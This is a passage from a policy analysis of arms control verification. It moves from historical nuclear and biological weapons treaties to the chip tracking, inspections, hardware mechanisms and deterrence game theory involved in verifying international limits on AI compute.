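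The paper shows that if opening up did not weaken a state militarily, an open deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. This bears on Aschenbrenner's claim that a decisive breakout dooms any agreement. With perfect monitoring, a state whose rival breaks out learns of it immediately and can respond as quickly as it could have without a deal. The deal therefore leaves it no worse off than the race would have, though that may still be a bad position. The result also assumes that the state has kept its ability to respond. If it dismissed its engineers after signing, it would start further behind.

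In practice, opening up creates a military risk. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base, and they may notice that its other stocks are low. Beyond some level of openness, the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this ceiling the security requirement. Suppose the ceiling limits the chance of detection to 40%. A deal is possible in the first example above, where the watcher needs 22%, but not when it needs 50%. In the second case, the talks fail even if both governments want a deal and neither plans to cheat.

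The gap between the minimum and the ceiling depends on what the deal limits and on what else is nearby. Uranium and plutonium for bombs come from a few large, slow plants. Turning that material into a bomb is a small, quick job that a state could do at almost any military base and pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors can therefore check a ban on producing the material without seeing much else, but they would have to search the bases to check a ban on making bombs.

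### Three arms races

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of one security service, and American officials took this as proof of guilt. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The security service's job was both to hide the weapons programmes and to guard him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup.

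Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have let the inspectors in everywhere if doing so had been safe, and that the United States would then not have invaded. The first claim is well supported, partly by recordings of Saddam's meetings. The second claim is doubtful, because inspectors returned in November 2002, entered palaces and found no stockpiles, but the United States still invaded four months later.

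The interwar case is more convincing. In the naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930), the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. The same governments discussed limiting armies and air forces too, but reached no agreement. A conscript army could expand quickly, and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers.

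Inspectors could have checked these forces, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany. But Britain feared that inspections would show France how weak British defences were and so discredit its promise to protect France from Germany. The United States worried about what Japan would learn about American defences in the Philippines.

In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little sign in the records they searched that governments limited the weapons that looked aggressive. Jervis's distinction between offence and defence, described earlier, offers this as another possible explanation, but each state claimed that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

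The three arms races are important cases because they account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending a safe way of checking compliance would have prevented.

### Telling a weapon from a civilian machine

Almost every military technology has some civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that this overlap makes agreement difficult in two ways. If the military version looks like the civilian one, inspectors must look more closely to detect a breach. And if the technology is deeply embedded in the economy or in other military work, close inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

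| | Embedded in little else | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Satellites or a few visits may be enough | A visit is simple but may reveal other secrets |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Inspectors must look closely, but can do so fairly safely | Inspectors must look closely, and every visit is risky |

AI, which Vaynman and Volpe put in a "dead zone" for arms control, belongs in the bottom right corner of the table. Nuclear arms are spread over most of it. A long-range missile in its silo is easy to recognise and has little to do with the civilian economy. A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors have to look inside it. But there are few such plants, and most only enrich uranium. Factories that make permitted missiles are harder to inspect because their other products are secret too.

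A state could avoid the problem by banning the civilian version as well. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles. No government would have accepted such a ban, and states lose more from a ban as the technology becomes more useful.

### What satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of missiles and bombers held by both superpowers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials had private doubts too, because an inspector who looked at the front end of a missile might learn how its warhead was designed. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which began in 1969, the Americans dropped the demand for inspectors and relied on satellites.

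The table shows the main nuclear agreements that followed.

| Agreement | Main limits | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers, at about 1,700 American and 2,400 Soviet | Satellites and other national intelligence |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections as well, including a permanent watch at one factory on each side |
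| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | Twelve kinds of inspection, plus exchanges of data |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year, plus data on every missile |

SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not reliably count the missiles themselves. Silos are well suited to counting because they take many months to dig and cannot move. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

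But the number of launchers is only a rough measure of danger. SALT I did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and in the following years both sides added thousands of warheads to their missiles while keeping their launchers within the limits. An agreement that covers only what is easy to see can shift competition to capabilities that are difficult to monitor.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference between 1964 and 1972 to better satellites. The United States had received its first satellite pictures in 1960, however, so the improvement was probably in their quality and coverage. Coe and Vaynman also mention in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind. By 1972 it had caught up, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of better satellites.

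### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites were not enough to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, because the missiles it banned were smaller than those in silos and travelled on trucks, which could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it thought inspectors would study weapons that the treaty would allow.

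The Americans changed their minds when they realized that, under the same rule, Soviet inspectors might see American stealth aircraft and advanced radar. The CIA wanted to drop inspections altogether. Officials nicknamed the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have allowed Soviet inspectors to search a cereal factory.

The most difficult site was a Soviet plant that had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The two had the same first stage, and both left the plant in closed canisters. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate to measure the second stage, where the missiles differed. Inspectors could use it to check whether a canister held a banned missile without learning much else about a permitted one. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images exceeded the limits on their size by several centimetres.

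In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the scanner raised the chance of detection without exposing many more secrets. The Soviet Union might still have hidden some missiles, but the United States no longer thought it needed to be certain.

The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by the summer of 1991, with each other's inspectors watching. The inspections continued for another ten years.

### Counting warheads

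START I and New START limited warheads, which SALT I had not done. Satellite images cannot show whether a missile carries one warhead or several, so both treaties allowed on-site inspections. Under New START, inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, and the host told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered. The inspectors could count the covered objects without learning how they were built.

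Random selection made even a few visits effective. Each missile also had its own identification number, so inspectors could compare what they found with the records that the two governments exchanged twice a year. The two countries carried out 328 such inspections. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons. These are small and easy to move, and checking them would have required searches of some of the most secret sites in either country.

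Missiles were therefore well suited to counting. They are large, slow to build and easy to tell from civilian goods. There are hundreds of them rather than millions, and they stay at known bases for years. Both sides also had so many that a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance.

### The end of the nuclear treaties

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. According to American intelligence officials, Russia flew the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some tests, and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Together the tests helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and put the missile on display, but a static display could not show the missile's range.

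The inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans found the breach through their own intelligence. They kept the missile's name secret until late 2017, which made their case harder for others to judge. The country checking compliance also has secrets to protect, because publishing its evidence can show a cheat how to avoid detection next time.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, years after its inspections had stopped. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* dates the halt to the pandemic, while Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates it to 2023. Both governments suspended inspections in 2020, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data.

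The United States accused Russia of breaking New START's inspection rules, not of exceeding the treaty's limits, though Trump called it "grossly violated". Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told ABC News that American intelligence could still tell on its own whether Russia was keeping its promises. Her claim is more plausible for missiles than for the warheads on them.

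Russia offered to keep observing the limits for a while, but the United States wanted a new agreement that included China, according to *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (Africanews, 2026). China refused because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia and the United States agreed in February to start new talks quickly, and *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 28 September, after that period had passed, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

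### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His advisers saw little military use for the weapons because germs act slowly and unpredictably, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that an American programme would teach poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing.

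His decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 10 April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work on the same microbes for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

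The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a maker of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Estimates for the whole programme, including military and agricultural laboratories, go as high as 60,000. According to Alibek, one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise. He also wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. Nixon's renunciation was sincere, but they had no way to check it.

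The first clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. Outside researchers could show only after the Cold War that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American teams visited several sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines. Alibek defected in 1992, and Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq's secret biological weapons also came to light through a defection, when Saddam's son-in-law left in 1995 over a family quarrel. In both countries,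 years of satellite pictures had not revealed what the defectors disclosed.

These discoveries did not lead to inspections. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its research on defence against biological weapons. A separate plan for mutual visits with Russia broke down in the mid-1990s. Russia kept its main military laboratories closed, and American drug companies disliked having Russian visitors in their plants.

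From 1995, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspicious sites. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The US negotiator said the measures would not catch cheats and would put defence research and trade secrets at risk. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample, clean up before a visit, and use the same tanks to make vaccines the next day. Visits frequent and thorough enough to catch a cheat would therefore have exposed far more than the United States would accept, which is the worst form of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

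America's European allies supported the protocol, though they had drug companies too. The new administration of George W. Bush disliked several other treaties, so the risk to secrets was probably not its only reason for opposing this one.

A working group set up in 2022 has tried again. In December 2024 it came close to agreeing on a modest package that included further talks on verification, but it could not reach the required consensus. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI system for verification. Software might detect unusual purchases or publications, but someone would still have to check what was in the tanks. The convention still had no inspectors at the start of 2026, and its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

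### What makes a technology checkable

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and still went unproven for almost two decades. Even a large programme is hard to detect unless its sites look different from lawful ones. Missile silos were recognisable, but Biopreparat's plants looked like drug factories from the outside.

The other features that helped were slow production, few sites, and few unrelated secrets near what inspectors had to see. It also helped if a cheater needed a lot of the banned item to gain anything. Biological weapons had almost none of these features.

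Negotiators can partly make up for a missing feature. They counted launchers when they could not count missiles, and the X-ray scanner at the Soviet factory revealed little beyond the one fact it was there to check. Another option is an independent inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle avoid the problem entirely, but both sides must trust that nobody has placed spies in the inspectorate, which Iraq had good reason to doubt. AI data centres have only some of the helpful features, and the next section examines how far devices and inspectors could make up for the missing ones.

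### Verification or political will

Many people would say that governments limit arms when they want to, and use arguments about inspections as an excuse when they don't. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that one should ask why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint world dominance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that states have pursued arms control for disarmament, stability and advantage, often all at once.

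Recent events support the objection. Russian and American missiles are as easy to count as they were when New START was signed in 2010, yet the treaty has expired and nothing has replaced it. The Soviet change of mind in the 1980s was also largely political, because the secrets were the same as before but the leaders judged them less important. Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the general staff, warned the leadership in August 1986 that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. Gorbachev's colleagues overruled him because they thought the army was protecting its reputation more than the country.

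Political will cannot explain everything, however. In the 1920s and 1930s the same governments, often at the same conferences, limited battleships but not aircraft. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed the biological convention and SALT I within seven weeks of each other. The Soviet Union broke the convention on an enormous scale, whereas it largely kept to the limits on launchers, which satellites could count. (It did break SALT I's companion treaty on missile defence, by building a radar that satellites could also see.)

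In the INF talks, the need to protect secrets determined what inspectors could see, even though both governments wanted a treaty by 1987. The Soviet Union was offering to let inspectors inside its missile factories, but the United States wanted them to stop at the gate because any right it gained in Soviet factories would also apply to American ones.

Vaynman combines the two explanations. A government that is 90% sure its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement. If political upheaval in the rival country lowers that to 50%, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with strong inspections. American officials were in this position in September 1987. They were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate when they met President Reagan in a Miami hotel to settle how strictly to check compliance with the INF Treaty.

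Chemical weapons are a hard case for both explanations. The chemical industry is as embedded in the economy as the drug industry, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has inspectors who visit factories. These weapons take tonnes of material, much of it made from ingredients that inspectors can trace. During inspections, the host may cover equipment unrelated to the ban. So better politics and a more traceable technology both helped. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, though none did in the convention's first 25 years in force.

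## Checking limits on AI development

Inspectors can check a limit on AI only if it applies to something they can find and count. Most proposals would limit compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems.

### Why inspectors would count chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares compute with the other things a developer needs. Electricity has too many other uses for anyone to account for all of it. Data, algorithms and trained models are digital and take up very little space, so people can copy and move them unseen. The largest training runs, by contrast, need thousands of expensive, specialised chips for months, along with the power and buildings to keep them running.

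Those chips also come from very few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of those chips. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use.

But counting chips does not measure how dangerous an AI system is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that outside experts can confirm, and that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Compute is a proxy for what governments care about, as missile launchers were in SALT I.

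### Declared and undeclared work

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier research on verification says it would help governments to know where the chips are, what their owners do with them, and what the resulting AIs can do. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.) Baker and colleagues turn this into four questions:

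- Did each data centre really do the work its owner declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did a known data centre also do work that nobody declared?
- Does anyone have a data centre that nobody declared?

A cheat will choose whichever kind of violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors have a 98% chance of detecting false declarations but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the system as a whole has about a 20% chance of catching a cheat. Better monitoring technology inside known data centres would not raise that figure.

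### Declaring chips and sites

Each country would begin by listing its large data centres, their owners and the number of chips in each. This would give inspectors a list to check. It would also show a rival where to attack, but governments have accepted that risk before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the two superpowers even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

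Declarations need no new technology, and outsiders can already check some of them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has identified the buildings for about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites.

### Matching declarations with production records

Inspectors would then compare the number of declared chips with the number that factories had made. To keep the comparison accurate, they would track each new chip from the factory to its data centre and eventually to its destruction. If fewer chips were declared than expected, inspectors would know that some were missing, but not where they were. The records would reveal chipmakers' output and customers, which companies usually keep private.

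Koopmanschap and Barten think this step is technically possible today. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips, and both writers consider a secret factory for the most advanced chips infeasible for now. But they do not address legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. Tracking new chips also would not locate those already sold, and the owners of hundreds of thousands or even millions of these are not publicly known.

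### Inspecting the sites

Inspectors at a data centre would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the records and look for tampering. They would not need to examine every chip. If they check a random share *p* of the chips and *n* of them are false or altered, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Checking a random one in every thousand chips gives a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip if 1,000 have been altered, and a 95% chance if 3,000 have. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also uses random samples when it inspects civilian nuclear sites, and aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

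Inspectors may learn more during visits than the agreement requires, as the last section discussed. Otherwise, visits are one of the more mature steps. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting the data centres that do large-scale training would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Inspectors still lack a secure, affordable way to confirm that a chip's internal design is what its maker claims.

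### Confirming what the chips do

A room full of chips looks much the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Baker and colleagues describe several tools that could tell the difference:

| Tool | Evidence | What it could expose | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | A signed record of the code, data and model | Models and data, if someone breaks the security | Chips not designed to resist a major power |
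| Taps on the network | A log of data passing between chips | The same, if the log leaks | Devices that both sides trust |
| Power meters and other sensors | Signs that the chips did more work than declared | How busy the site is | Small amounts of work lost in the margin of error |
| Re-running samples of the work | Whether the declared work gives the claimed result | Models and data, unless a secure site does the re-running | Telling real work from a convincing fake |

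*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, proposes a way to use such evidence without revealing secrets. As a data centre works, its hardware produces a "cryptographic commitment", a short code that can later be used to confirm what the data were but doesn't reveal them. The owner later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the code and run the other side's tests, and only the results leave the building. The tests also stay secret, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

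Parts of this already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), by the Oxford report's lead author, describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration relied on hardware that can keep a computation secret, such as the "confidential computing" features of Nvidia's newest chips. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them against a determined attack by the United States or China.

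His caution seems right. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security chips in 2020. They estimate that replacing four million insecure AI chips would cost about $120 billion, and the world now has several times as many. Separate devices attached to existing chips look more practical, and the Oxford team thinks focused work might produce them within months. But each side would have to make sure the other's devices did not spy on it or sabotage its computers.

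The Oxford team judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic of a group of AI chips, but says that further analysis would have to establish whether the chips' work followed the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals still depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained.

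### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually detect a data centre that draws at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. This estimate comes from a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 100,000 chips could escape notice if someone tried to hide it, though this would be difficult.

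Whistleblowers and interviews with staff can reveal violations that satellites cannot detect. These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can search for violations without the other side's consent, but this means more spying between rivals.

Nuclear inspectors also have difficulty finding secret sites. The IAEA has no reliable method of its own and depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. Its early inspections focused on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them. Governments then gave the agency wider powers to visit suspect places. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of each type of nuclear verification, though only a few states are known to have tried to cheat, and undetected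 violations would not be in the record.

All of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments could quickly extend if they became more worried.

### A hidden site compared with a frontier run

Suppose a declared frontier training run uses 100,000 H100s for 90 days, and treat all 20.2 million chips in the world as H100s. If hidden chips worked just as efficiently, they would need the following times to do the same amount of computing:

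| Hidden chips | Share of the world's chips | Time to match the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 25 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3 months |
| 200,000 | 1% | 6 weeks |

In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that verification is feasible partly because about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. But the table shows that if one country held all of the remaining 1%, it could do the work of the frontier run twice in three months. In practice those chips probably have many owners, and a state would first have to bring them together.

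Ten thousand H100 chips would take years to match the frontier run, but they could train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, in 12 days if they ran at 40% of their top speed. This calculation uses the estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that training the model took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

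Kokotajlo also argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. That is plausible if the declared projects keep advancing, as he proposes. It is less reassuring under a complete halt, because even a slow secret project could then take the lead.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Some researchers want to build the checking into the hardware. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor that sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case. The processor could prove to another country what the chip had done and stop the chip from doing certain things. It would disable itself if anyone tampered with the case.

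For instance, the processor could slow the chip down unless it regularly received a new digital licence. Chips that disappeared from a declared data centre would soon be of little use. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner could issue its own licences while the other side only watched. This would reveal cheating without letting a rival shut the chips down.

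Rivals would also have to trust the design of the devices. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security chips are good enough, because manufacturers are in a hurry and buyers can't easily judge security. They suggest countries could develop an open design together. If that required too much trust, each device could contain two processors, one from each side, and would lock unless both gave the same answer. A hidden flaw in one processor would then not be enough to deceive the other side. Inspectors would watch the factories and take about one in a thousand finished devices for detailed examination.

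Nobody has yet built such a system for use between rivals. The Oxford team estimates that new features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to begin with inspectors, seals and devices added to existing chips.

### Why imperfect checks may be enough

A system that can miss 10,000 chips may look too weak to hold an agreement together. However, a small hidden site needs a long time to achieve anything, which gives others more chances to discover it. Suppose spies, satellites and whistleblowers together have a 5% chance of exposing a 10,000-chip site in any month. Over the 30 months it needs to match the frontier run, the chance of exposure is

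1 − 0.95³⁰,

or about 79%. A site with 100,000 chips needs only three months, but it is easier to find. If the monthly chance is 30%, the chance of exposure before it finishes is about 66%.

Coe and Vaynman's formula from the last section also supports this. In that section's first example, the other side needed a 22% chance of detecting the secret programme. If scarce chips cut the programme's chance of success from 10% to 2% per round, about 4% would be enough. Aarne and Petrie likewise conclude that a verified agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though they acknowledge their model is simple.

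The 79% figure assumes that each month brings the same chance of discovery, however long a site has stayed hidden, but a site that has stayed hidden for a year is probably well hidden and more likely to stay that way. Exposure also deters cheating only if the other side can still respond in time.

### Better algorithms

The compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling because researchers find more efficient methods. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have a fixed threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA assumes a bomb takes, though critics think this figure is too high.

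If the computing needed to match a given model halves every year, then after two years the hidden site with 10,000 chips could equal the original frontier model in seven and a half months instead of 30. The chance of exposing it in time would drop from 79% to 32%. Negotiators could lower the legal limit to keep up, but then more people would have enough chips to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the monitoring of known chips or the tracking of new ones, which depend less on the size of a site. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would already require monitoring for groups of more than 16 H100s, and a satellite could not detect a site near that size.

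Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms. Those restrictions would be harder to check than limits on training, because research can need few people and little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check them, and warns that work on verification could also show people how to evade them.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any system can enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Rules on chip production could extend that time. They would matter most during a pause, because Gan finds that the time available to respond shrinks as compute grows.

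### Training, research and customer service on the same chips

A ban on new training would leave most chips running, because companies need them to answer customers. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring by distinguishing training from inference, which is the running of a finished model. One approach is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, which generally hampers large training runs more than inference. Another is to check whether the declared model reproduces a sample of the declared answers. However, the same model can give slightly different answers each time, and the samples may contain customers' private conversations, so the check would have to take place on a computer that both sides guard.

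The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Developers now often train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, so training includes a great deal of inference. A finished model that writes code for AI researchers is doing inference, even though it helps build its successor.

Kokotajlo suggests a compute budget, with 80% for customers and 20% for research and development. That would be easier to check than a complete ban because a small error in measurement would matter less. But inspectors would still need to know who the customers were and what they were doing with the model.

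### Military sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for work that they would never show a rival. To allow for this, the Oxford team suggests that governments keep AI data centres away from other secret sites, so that inspectors could visit without seeing anything else. It also calls for research on containerised data centres, which inspectors could check before the armed forces moved them to an undisclosed place.

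The team rates the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI in weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. Verifying limits on large-scale training is more promising, because a drone or missile carries far too little compute to train a frontier model.

A general exemption for military sites would be dangerous, since one large secret data centre could contain enough chips for a frontier run. Negotiators could instead allow each side a fixed number of uninspected chips and use production records to check that no others were unaccounted for. The number would have to be small because, according to the table above, 100,000 exempt chips would let an army repeat the frontier run every three months.

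Nuclear inspectors have never had unrestricted access either. Under the IAEA's strongest widely used rules, the agency can ask to take samples almost anywhere in a country. If a government says it cannot let inspectors into a particular place, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them at a neighbouring one.

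## Answering a breach in time

Detection alone does not deter cheating. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland in breach of two treaties. Everyone knew within hours, but France did not use its stronger army. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection – What?* (1961) that a government thinking of breaking an arms agreement cares less about discovery than about what the injured country will do next. The threat of a response deters only if the injured country has enough time to respond and prefers responding to letting the breach go.

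### A game with a deadline

Gan builds both conditions into a small game. Two countries have paused AI development, with the follower six months behind the leader. They agree on how much monitoring to pay for, and then each decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret. If monitoring exposes a breach in time, the other country can restart its own programme.

Each country's payoff is C = 2.5 if both pause, T = 3.2 if it advances alone, R = 1.0 if both race and S = 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race.

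These payoffs rest on assumptions. Gan derives them from a value of 1 for survival and 4 for strategic control, some development costs, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if both sides pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. He says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The game can therefore show how the parts of an agreement depend on each other, but it can't predict how long a real agreement would last.

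A country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to restart is believable. A cheat therefore ends up with R if the other side catches it in time and T if not. Complying is at least as good as cheating when the chance of timely detection is at least

(T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2,

or about 32%.

That is a low bar, but it means a government that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence at this level works only on a government that makes the same calculation. A leader who values control more, or who underestimates the monitoring, might still take the chance.

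Better monitoring soon becomes too expensive. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race (C minus R), so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed prices, spending the full 1.5 would raise the chance of catching a breach in time to about 49% at the start of the pause. Cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would cost each country about 5.2.

### Why the response window shrinks

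At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Gan treats this as the leader's response window, assuming the leader can restart immediately. But factories keep making chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months in his example. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner, even though neither side has openly advanced.

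| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Payoff from restraint after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The shorter the window, the harder inspectors must look to keep the same 32% chance of finding a breach in time. Once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from restraint. From then on, each country would do better in an open race, where its payoff is 1.0, than under an agreement with that much monitoring.

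A fixed standard for detection can therefore become useless without anyone noticing. A standard of finding any breach within a year works well enough at first. But if a breach begins in month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the standard even though the follower has already overtaken the leader.

Several changes would move the deadline:

| Change to the example | Last month in which restraint can hold |
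|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous. Gan's simulation suggests it would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, so there is less to gain by cheating and more money for monitoring. But the two sides would also have to check each other's safety research, and the benefit disappears if this raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

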